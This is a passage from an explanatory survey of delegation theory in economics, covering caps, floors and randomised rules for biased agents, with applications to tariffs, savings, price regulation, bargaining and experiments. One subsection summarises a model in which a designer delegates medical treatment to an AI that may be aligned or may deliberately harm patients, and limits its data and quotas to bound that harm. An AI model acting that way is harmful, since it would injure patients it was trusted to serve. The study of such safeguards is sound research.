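m(θ) = θ + b − (b/2)e^(−(1 − b − θ)/b)

for states up to 1 − b, and m(0) is the default a₀.

The variance has to rise with the average investment to stop the manager from exaggerating. Headquarters keeps the variance as low as possible by setting it to zero in the weakest market, so the manager must invest exactly the default a₀ there, whichever set headquarters draws from the lottery. He would rather invest b, so every permitted set must contain a₀ and exclude every amount closer to b than a₀ is. The gap is therefore necessary, and no lottery over intervals is optimal, because an interval that contained both a₀ and a larger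 investment would also contain the amounts in the gap.

To prove that no incentive-compatible rule does better, He and colleagues find odds under which every such rule loses at least a₀². For a bias of 1/2, they put 18% of the probability on the weakest market, 30% on the strongest, and the rest on states between 0 and 1/2. Under these odds, the average state above any θ up to 1/2 is θ + b, so headquarters has no reason to prefer one cap in the responsive range to another.

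Headquarters can also carry out the rule in two stages. In the simplest version for a bias of 1/2, each random interval is a single amount. Headquarters first draws an amount between 5.92 and 15.92 million and announces it. The manager then either keeps the default of 4.08 million or applies for the larger amount, and headquarters approves an application with probability of about 68%. In state 0.2 he wants seven million, so he applies only if the announced amount is below 9.92 million. He must see the amount before choosing, because otherwise he would decide based on the average of all possible amounts.

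He and colleagues compare this with capital budgeting, in which large projects must clear a hurdle before a firm commits large sums. They suggest it may help explain why firms' investment tends to be either very low or fairly high. The comparison supports the hurdle better than the lottery. Economists usually explain lumpy investment by the costs of adjusting capital, which would produce the same pattern even if headquarters and managers had the same aims.

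If headquarters knows only that the manager's bias lies between 0 and b, the rule designed for b remains optimal, even if the bias is related to the state in some unknown way.

### When the bias depends on the state

The default and gap are useful because the parties disagree even in the weakest market. Suppose the manager's ideal is b₀ + (1 + β)θ, where b₀ is his bias in the weakest market and β is the rate at which the bias grows with θ. He et al. find that the default, gap and random interval remain optimal if the bias is constant or shrinks as θ rises, and also if it grows, as long as b₀ is large enough.

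If the bias grows from a small enough b₀, headquarters can let the manager have his ideal decision in weak markets. It then permits every decision from b₀ up to a random cap. For example, a manager who wants 0.1 + 1.5θ should get a random cap that never falls below a guaranteed level, while one who wants 0.5 + 0.75θ should get a default with a gap.

The manager may also want to invest too much in some markets and too little in others. McGovern and colleagues solve this case by separately treating the states on each side of the point of agreement, where both parties want the same investment. With the excitable manager from the introduction, headquarters lets him have his ideal investment near that point and uses lotteries to restrain him further away. With the conservative manager, the lotteries are most variable near the point of agreement, and headquarters randomises even at that point.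 A safe middle option would be too attractive to him in stronger and weaker markets, where headquarters wants a more extreme investment than he does. The variance discourages him from choosing the middle in those markets, whereas headquarters prevented this with a gap in the permitted investments when the odds were known.

They also find that tying decisions together no longer helps if the principal doesn't know how the states of different decisions are related. For example, if two markets are both at their strongest, headquarters wants to invest a total of 20 million, so fixing the total at 10 million gives a loss of 0.5. With a bias of 0.4, using the best random rule separately in each market limits the total loss to about 0.25. Frankel's principal could rely on budgets and quotas because she knew the distribution of the states. The result for separate rules requires that each party's losses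 add up across decisions and that its ideal choices follow a similar pattern in each decision.

### When only the average is known

Jia considers a principal who knows the average state but nothing else about the odds. The best rule is then a random cap, provided the average state is above the bias. If the average state is μ, headquarters draws a cap between μ and 1 and announces it. The probability that the cap is no higher than c is

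½e^(−(1 − c)/b)

for any c from μ up to, but not including, 1. With the remaining probability of 1/2, the cap is 1, or ten million.

Suppose the average state is 0.5 and the bias is 0.4. The cap is then five million with a probability of 14%, ten million with a probability of 50%, and somewhere in between otherwise. In the worst case, headquarters' expected loss is

b²(1 − e^(−(1 − μ)/b)),

or about 0.114. The best fixed cap is 7.5 million, with a worst-case loss of 0.1375. The odds that hurt this cap most put 77% of the probability on state 0.35, the highest state in which the manager still gets his ideal, and 23% on state 1. A random cap does better because no distribution of states can be the worst one for every cap that headquarters might draw.

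Knowing the average state changes the answer because headquarters can rule out a market that is certain to be at its weakest. It can therefore accept a loss of b² in weak markets if it loses less in strong ones. Under the random cap, its expected loss falls linearly between state μ − b and state 1 − b. The average of a linear function depends only on the average state, so rearranging the odds within this range with the same average cannot raise the loss. Headquarters does not need a low default protected by a gap.

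A higher average state raises the lowest caps. A larger bias makes low caps more likely, although the cap is still ten million half the time. If the average state is below the bias, a random cap is no longer enough, and headquarters also needs a lottery over the final investment. Jia then treats the average as unknown and finds that the worst possible average is a₀, which gives a loss of a₀². This confirms the result of He and colleagues by a different method.

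Jia acknowledges that organisations rarely set legal limits at random, and suggests tiered approvals or varying spending allowances as practical equivalents. He warns that a random cap may stop being optimal when the agent's bias varies with the state.

### Why the answers differ

Convex sets, random caps and defaults with gaps each protect against a different kind of ignorance. The next table compares three rules for a manager with a bias of 0.4: the best cap when all states are equally likely, Jia's random cap for an average state of 0.5, and the rule of He and colleagues, with a default of 3.55 million and a gap up to 4.45 million.

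| Rule | Worst case over all odds | Worst case if the average state is 0.5 | Loss if all states are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of 6 million | 0.160 | 0.160 | 0.075 |
| Random cap from 5 to 10 million | 0.160 | 0.114 | 0.103 |
| Default, gap and random interval | 0.126 | 0.126 | 0.116 |

Each rule is the best of the three for the information it assumes. However, this insurance can increase the principal's loss. If states are in fact equally likely, both random rules do worse than a fixed investment of five million, which gives a loss of 0.083. A principal with even a rough idea of the odds should therefore hesitate before adopting either random rule.

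The table assumes that the manager always takes the nearest permitted decision. If he may choose differently, the figures for the two caps stay the same, because an interval leaves him only one best choice. The figures for the rule with a gap no longer hold, because in the weakest market he is indifferent between the default and 4.45 million, and a manager who minds overshooting less than undershooting would choose the larger amount if it were available. A gap helps a principal who is sure how the manager will respond to it but unsure of the odds, and is risky for one who is unsure how he will respond. According to McGovern and colleagues, the convex sets of Alonso and colleagues remain optimal when the principal also does not know the odds.

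### An AI whose alignment is unknown

In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2026) apply worst-case reasoning to a designer who delegates medical treatment decisions to an AI. The AI either shares the designer's aims or tries to do as much harm as possible. The designer's payoff is 1 if the treatment works, −1 if it doesn't, and 0 if the patient is left untreated. The designer knows how often the treatment works in each group of patients, but not which patients it will help.

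The designer fixes the share of each group that the AI must treat and limits how informative the AI's data can be, for example by withholding some variables or making them coarser. A delegation set for each patient would be of little use, because the only options are to treat or not, and removing one would leave the AI no choice. In the standard problem, the principal restricts only the agent's decisions, not its information.

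Suppose the treatment works for 4/9 of a group, and the designer weights the worst case 5/8 and the best case 3/8. The AI has unrestricted data and must treat 4/9 of the patients. An aligned AI treats exactly those who would benefit, for a payoff of 4/9, while a hostile one treats only patients who wouldn't, for −4/9. The weighted payoff is −1/9, so treating nobody is better.

The designer can do better by restricting the data so that no patient's estimated chance of success is below 1/3, and having the AI treat 1/6 of the group. An aligned AI can still find patients who are certain to benefit, for a payoff of 1/6. The most harm a hostile AI can do is to treat patients with a 1/3 chance of success, for a payoff of −1/18. The weighted payoff is now 1/36. In a group where treatment usually works, the designer should instead limit how confidently the data can identify patients who will benefit.

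A quota alone does not improve the trade-off. With unrestricted data, each unit gained in the best case means a unit lost in the worst case. Like Frankel's quotas, this one ties many decisions together, but Frankel's rules lead every type of agent to behave as the principal would. Here, a hostile AI fills its quota with the wrong patients, so the quota only limits how many it can harm.

Fudenberg and Liang find that the designer should rely on the AI first in groups where the treatment works about half the time. As the designer gives more weight to the worst case, it should withdraw the AI first from the groups where the outcome is most predictable. The model does not cover an AI that is only partly misaligned, which would be closer to the biased manager of the standard problem.

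## Caps and floors in trade, budgets, regulation and bargaining

Delegation theory applies to more than bosses and employees. In a trade agreement, the principal is a group of governments that includes the agent. In a savings plan, the principal and the agent are the same person at different times.

| Setting | Principal | Agent | What only the agent knows | What the agent wants too much of | Typical best set |
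|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade agreement | the governments jointly, when they negotiate | the importing government, later | political pressure at home | protection | a cap on tariffs |
| Savings or budget rule | the planner | the spender | how urgent the spending is | present spending | a cap on spending |
| Price regulation | the regulator | a monopolist | its costs | a high price | a cap on prices |
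| Legislation | the full legislature | a specialist committee | how a policy will work | its favoured programme | a cap on the programme |
| Bargaining | the proposer | a party who can veto | its own ideal | the status quo | a floor |
| Procurement | the organisation | a purchasing division | the value of the goods | spending | a cap on expected spending |

### A tariff cap worked through

In Amador and Bagwell's model, governments sign an agreement before they know how much political pressure they will face. The importing government later learns the state θ, the weight it gives to domestic producers' profits. At θ = 1, it values a euro of profit the same as a euro for consumers. It then picks a tariff from the permitted set, ignoring the harm to foreign exporters. Governments rarely pay each other compensation under the rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO), so the model excludes transfers.

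In the paper's main example, consumers in each country demand 1 − p units at price p. Home producers supply p/2 and foreign producers supply p. The free-trade price is 4/7, and a tariff of 1/6 per unit, or 29% of that price, stops trade. The home government's ideal tariff is (8θ − 5)/[4(17 − 2θ)], and the two governments' joint ideal is 4(θ − 1)/(25 − 4θ).

Suppose θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 1 and 1.6. The next table gives tariffs as percentages of the free-trade price.

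| Weight θ | Home government's ideal | Jointly best tariff | Tariff under the best cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.8 | 0 | 8.8 |
| 1.15 | 12.5 | 5.1 | 12.5 |
| 1.3 | 16.4 | 10.6 | 16.4 |
| 1.45 | 20.5 | 16.4 | 16.4 |
| 1.6 | 24.7 | 22.6 | 16.4 |

The bias shrinks from 8.8 percentage points to about two as the pressure rises. At high tariffs little trade is left, so a further increase does less harm abroad.

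To check that a cap is best, let the decision y be the home producers' profit, which rises with the tariff. The home government's payoff is θy + h(y), where h is consumer surplus plus tariff revenue. The joint payoff also includes foreign welfare v(y). In the example,

h(y) = ½(−1 + 9√y − 17y) and v(y) = ¼(2 − 6√y + 9y).

The second derivatives of h and v are −(9/8)y^(−3/2) and (3/8)y^(−3/2), so the curvature ratio κ is (−9/8 + 3/8)/(−9/8) = 2/3 at every decision. At the home government's ideal, the foreign country loses (7 − 4θ)/12 for each extra unit of profit.

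The first condition for a cap is that (2/3)F(θ) + (7 − 4θ)f(θ)/12 never decreases over the states where the government is free to choose. If all states are equally likely, the slope of this expression is f/3, which is positive, so the condition holds. For other distributions, the condition becomes f + (7/4 − θ)f′ ≥ 0, so the density can fall as θ rises, but not too fast.

The cap itself comes from the averaging condition. If it binds above θ̂, then

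E[θ | θ ≥ θ̂] − θ̂ = (7 − 4θ̂)/12.

If the highest possible weight is θ̄, this gives θ̂ = 3θ̄ − 7/2, or 1.3 in the example. For any θ above 1.3, the average in the second condition is (θ − 1.3)/2, which is less than (2/3)(θ − 1.3), as required. The governments jointly want less protection than the home government even when θ is 1, so they need no floor. The cap is therefore the best of all sets.

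The example is also a version of the earlier linear case. The two governments together rank tariffs as the home government would if its weight were 1.5θ − 0.875. The slope is 1.5, and when states are equally likely, gaps help only if the slope exceeds 2.

Here the cap cuts the expected joint loss, measured against the jointly best tariffs, by only about 7%. It binds in half of the states, but the bias is smallest in those. A single fixed tariff would be about 15% worse than no agreement. If θ̄ were close to 7/4, the best cap would be almost high enough to stop trade, so the agreement would hardly restrain anyone.

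Amador and Bagwell also consider payments between governments, with part of the money lost in transfer. In the example, the cap remains optimal if at least half of any payment is lost. If less is lost, the governments could do better by letting the importer buy the right to a higher tariff.

### Observed tariff rules

WTO members negotiate caps on their tariffs, called tariff bindings, and many apply tariffs well below them. Trade economists call the difference binding overhang. In a simulation by Bouet and Laborde, cited by Amador and Bagwell, world trade falls by 9.9% if the major economies raise their tariffs to the permitted levels. The delegation model explains both the caps and the overhang, since a government under little pressure chooses a tariff below its cap.

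However, the existence of caps doesn't show that negotiators were solving a delegation problem, because other theories lead to similar predictions. Horn, Maggi and Staiger attribute binding overhang to the cost of writing detailed contracts. Maggi and Rodríguez-Clare explain caps by the lobbying that follows when a government can set a tariff below its limit.

*Delegation Theory and the Delegation of Tariff-Negotiation Authority* (Bagwell and Amador, 2019) applies the theory within one government. Congress is the principal and the president, who negotiates with other countries, is the agent. The president answers to a national electorate and wants lower tariffs than Congress does. During the talks he learns how likely the other side's concessions are to be effective. If the bias is small and the density of the state never falls, Congress should set a floor on the tariffs he can negotiate.

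American law has contained such floors. The 1934 trade act let the president cut tariffs by up to 50%. The limit for most goods was 15% in 1955, 20% in 1958 and 50% again in 1962. Some renewals also set "peril points", below which he could go only if he explained his reasons to Congress. This political burden resembles money burning, and in the model Congress gains nothing by imposing it. The model explains the floors, but without a measure of the president's bias, any of these percentages could count as optimal.

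### Savers and governments tempted to overspend

In the savings problem that Amador, Werning and Angeletos solved in 2006, the principal is a person making a plan and the agent is the same person later. The state θ is the value of immediate spending, which no outsider can verify. The later self gives the future only a fraction δ of the weight the planner does. In state θ, the planner therefore wants what the later self would choose in state δθ, so the bias grows with θ.

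The best rule is a cap on spending, or equivalently a minimum level of saving. It binds above the state θ̂ at which

θ̂ = δE[θ | θ ≥ θ̂].

For example, suppose δ is 0.8 and θ is uniformly distributed between 0.5 and 1.5. Then θ̂ is 1. If the payoff from spending is logarithmic in both periods, the later self spends a share θ/(θ + δ) of the money, so the planner should require savings of at least 44%. In the most urgent state, the planner would want to spend 60% and the later self 65%, but the rule allows only 56%.

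In Amador and Bagwell's restatement, the result requires that F(θ) + (1 − δ)θf(θ) never decrease as θ rises to the cutoff. If urgent needs are much rarer than moderate ones, a minimum-savings rule may not be best.

The same reasoning supports capping public spending when a government knows more than voters about what it needs but is too eager to spend. Such a cap is harder to enforce, since a government can often change or ignore its own rules. Marina Halac and Pierre Yared have studied such fiscal rules, including ones backed by only limited penalties.

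Voters may also not know who will be in power. Dovis, Kirpalani and Sublet find that society should then give the executive both a cap and a floor. Policy would otherwise depend on which faction governs as well as on events, and society dislikes that extra variation. If the variation or the bias is large enough, the executive should have no choice. The constitution in Laussel and Long's model has a cap and a floor for a similar reason. Dovis and colleagues' result depends on one person or party deciding alone. They find that the best set is discrete when factions bargain in a legislature.

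### Price caps for a firm that can close

Alonso and Matouschek were the first to treat the regulation of a monopolist as a delegation problem. The regulator cannot pay or tax the firm, and only the firm knows its costs. Suppose demand at price p is 1 − p and the unit cost c is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.4. The firm wants to charge (1 + c)/2, while a regulator who counts profits and consumer surplus equally wants a price of c. The bias, which is the gap between these two prices, is (1 − c)/2, so it shrinks as costs rise.

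In this example the averaging condition gives a cap equal to the average cost, 0.2, and every type of firm charges that price. But a firm with costs above 0.2 loses money on every unit. Alonso and Matouschek assume such a firm produces anyway, while Amador and Bagwell (2022), in *Regulating a monopolist with uncertain costs without transfers*, allow it to close.

| Rule | Share of cost types that produce | Expected total surplus |
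|---|---|---|
| no regulation | all | 0.245 |
| cap of 0.2, firm must produce | all | 0.320 |
| cap of 0.2, firm may close | half | 0.200 |
| cap of 0.4, firm may close | all | 0.300 |

A regulator who overlooked the possibility of closure would do worse than one who did nothing. At a cap of 0.4, the firm with the highest cost just breaks even. Amador and Bagwell find that setting the cap at this break-even point is the best rule when closure is never worthwhile, provided that the density of costs and the curvature of consumer surplus and profit meet their conditions.

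Sometimes the regulator should let the least efficient types close. If costs can be as high as 0.8 and the firm has no fixed cost, every cap between 0.5 and 0.8 gives the same expected surplus. A lower cap reduces the prices of firms that stay open but makes more firms close, and the two effects cancel. A fixed cost favours a lower cap, because closing a firm saves that cost. Amador and Bagwell prove that, with a fixed cost, linear demand and equally likely costs, some high-cost types should close if the break-even price of the highest-cost type is above the lowest monopoly price. The firm must then produce either nothing or at least a certain amount, so there is a gap in the permitted outputs.

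The ban on payments is essential, because a price cap is not optimal if the regulator can freely tax and subsidise the firm. Wei and Zou (2025) model a regulator that can tax but not subsidise. Under their conditions, the best policy leaves prices below a benchmark untaxed and taxes higher prices at increasing rates, which may become prohibitive.

Regulators usually defend price caps on the grounds that a firm keeps the profit from any cost it saves. In Amador and Bagwell's model, the firm can't lower its costs, so the model gives a separate reason for price caps. We can't infer from the popularity of price caps which reason matters in practice.

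### Committees and parties with a veto

Alonso and Matouschek also apply their results to legislative rules. A legislature may rely, for example, on a committee that understands agriculture but wants larger farm programmes than most legislators do. If this bias is constant and the density does not fall too fast, the legislature should promise to pass any programme up to a certain size.

Many legislatures instead vote yes or no on the committee's bill, without amendments. Hu and Lei point out that this closed rule seems incompatible with interval delegation. A legislature that can still reject the bill has not committed itself to the permitted range.

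Kartik and colleagues study a bargaining problem in which the proposer commits to a menu but the other party can always keep the status quo. Suppose Congress wants to spend ten billion dollars on a new programme, whatever the circumstances. The president has an ideal amount, v, that Congress does not know, and can veto the bill, which leaves spending at zero. Congress gives the president discretion in order to avoid a veto, whereas the principals in earlier sections gave the agent discretion in order to use the agent's information.

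Measure spending in units of ten billion and let Congress permit everything from c to 1. A president with an ideal below c/2 vetoes the bill, and one with an ideal between c/2 and c accepts c. If Congress simply wants as much spending as possible up to 1, raising c slightly changes expected spending at the rate

F(c) − F(c/2) − (c/2)f(c/2).

The first two terms measure the gain from presidents who accept the minimum, and the last measures the loss from additional vetoes. If the density of v decreases from v = 0 to v = 1, the loss exceeds the gain at every c, so Congress should let the president choose any amount up to ten billion. If the density increases, Congress should offer ten billion or nothing.

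Kartik and colleagues show that a menu from c to 1 is optimal, even compared with lotteries, if the proposer has linear or quadratic loss and the density is log-concave, as a normal density is. For a normal distribution with a standard deviation of three billion, the best menus are as follows.

| President's average ideal, in billions | Permitted spending, in billions | Chance of a veto |
|---|---|---|
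| 4 | 6.0 to 10 | 37% |
| 5 | 7.5 to 10 | 34% |
| 6 | 9.1 to 10 | 31% |

Congress gives the president less discretion as his likely aims move closer to its own, because it has less reason to fear a veto and so makes fewer concessions. This reverses the ally principle, under which an agent with closer aims gets more discretion. A more risk-averse Congress offers a wider menu.

A veto and a monopolist's option to close are similar constraints, and *The Economics of Convex Function Intervals* treats them together. In these two examples, though, they have opposite effects. The regulator has to permit higher prices, which are further from its ideal, to keep the firm open, while Congress has to permit lower spending to avoid a veto.

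### Buying through a division

Thereze and Vaidya (2026), in *Delegated Contracting*, study an organisation whose purchasing division negotiates with a supplier. The division knows how valuable the goods are but worries too little about what they cost. Only the supplier knows its own costs. The division offers the supplier a menu of prices and quantities, so the organisation must decide which menus to permit.

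The supplier may infer from the menu how much the division values the goods. Thereze and Vaidya prove that the organisation can achieve exactly those outcomes under which the supplier would still participate and reveal its costs truthfully if it knew the division's information. This result lets them find the best restrictions without working through every possible negotiation.

The division should be free to offer its preferred menu as long as the value of the goods is below a cutoff. This amounts to a cap on expected spending, so the organisation does not need to cap each purchase. Under further assumptions about the supplier's costs, the organisation can simply publish a maximum price for each quantity and permit any menu that respects those prices. The analysis assumes that the organisation can observe and enforce the limits, an assumption that would fail if the division could make side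 deals.

### Do people choose such sets?

Direct evidence is scarce and comes mostly from laboratories. In an experiment reported in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge* (Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof, 2026), 466 participants played managers and workers. Only the worker knew which of four states had occurred. In each of three states, both parties preferred the same project among A, B and C. In the fourth, A, B and C gave the manager 120, 80 and 10 points and the worker 10, 80 and 120. Before the worker chose, the manager could forbid some of the projects.

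The researchers varied the probability of the conflict state. The next table shows which projects managers permitted in the last ten of 20 rounds in which they had to delegate, and the expected points from permitting all three projects, only A and B, or only A.

| Chance of conflict | Best set | Managers permitting three, two or one project | Expected points from three, two or one |
|---|---|---|---|
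| 25% | A, B and C | 66%, 29%, 5% | 73, 68, 50 |
| 40% | A and B | 14%, 64%, 23% | 60, 70, 64 |
| 60% | A | 13%, 45%, 42% | 43, 73, 83 |

Managers restricted workers more when conflict was more likely, as the theory predicts. When conflict was most likely, managers were less accurate, and more than half permitted too much. Most of these managers permitted two projects and lost about nine points on average, while those who permitted all three lost about 39.

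Workers mostly behaved as the theory assumes. In the conflict state, those with full discretion chose C, the project that hurt the manager most, in 75% to 87% of cases, and the compromise in the rest. Workers who could choose only between A and B usually chose the one that was better for them, so they showed little sign of punishing managers for restricting them.

When managers could instead keep the decision and ask for advice, they delegated in only 29% to 37% of cases. In theory, advice could serve them at least as well in this game, so delegating this rarely was not clearly a mistake. In later rounds that allowed only full delegation, managers delegated in 15% of cases when the chance of conflict was 40%, and in 6% when it was 60%. Being able to restrict the worker may therefore make managers more willing to delegate, although this comparison is between different stages of the experiment.

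Wilson (2025), in *Designing Delegation*, compared restricted delegation with take-it-or-leave-it offers in a bargaining experiment. Delegation greatly increased total gains, but a significant part of the increase came from principals giving agents more discretion than was optimal for the principals. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof's results don't show a general tendency to give too much discretion. With a 40% chance of conflict, the only case in which managers could err in either direction, more of them permitted too little than too much.

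Three projects are too few to show whether people can find the right cap on a continuous scale, or whether they would leave a gap where one helps. Field evidence is even scarcer. Amador and Bagwell cite work by Beshkar, Bond and Rho, who predict that smaller countries should have higher tariff caps and more binding overhang, and the data support this. Their work tests how the height of a cap varies, but they consider only caps, so it can't show that a cap is better than other sets. A more demanding test would be to check whether, among governments whose tariffs are at the cap, the cap equals the jointly best tariff on average, as the averaging condition requires.
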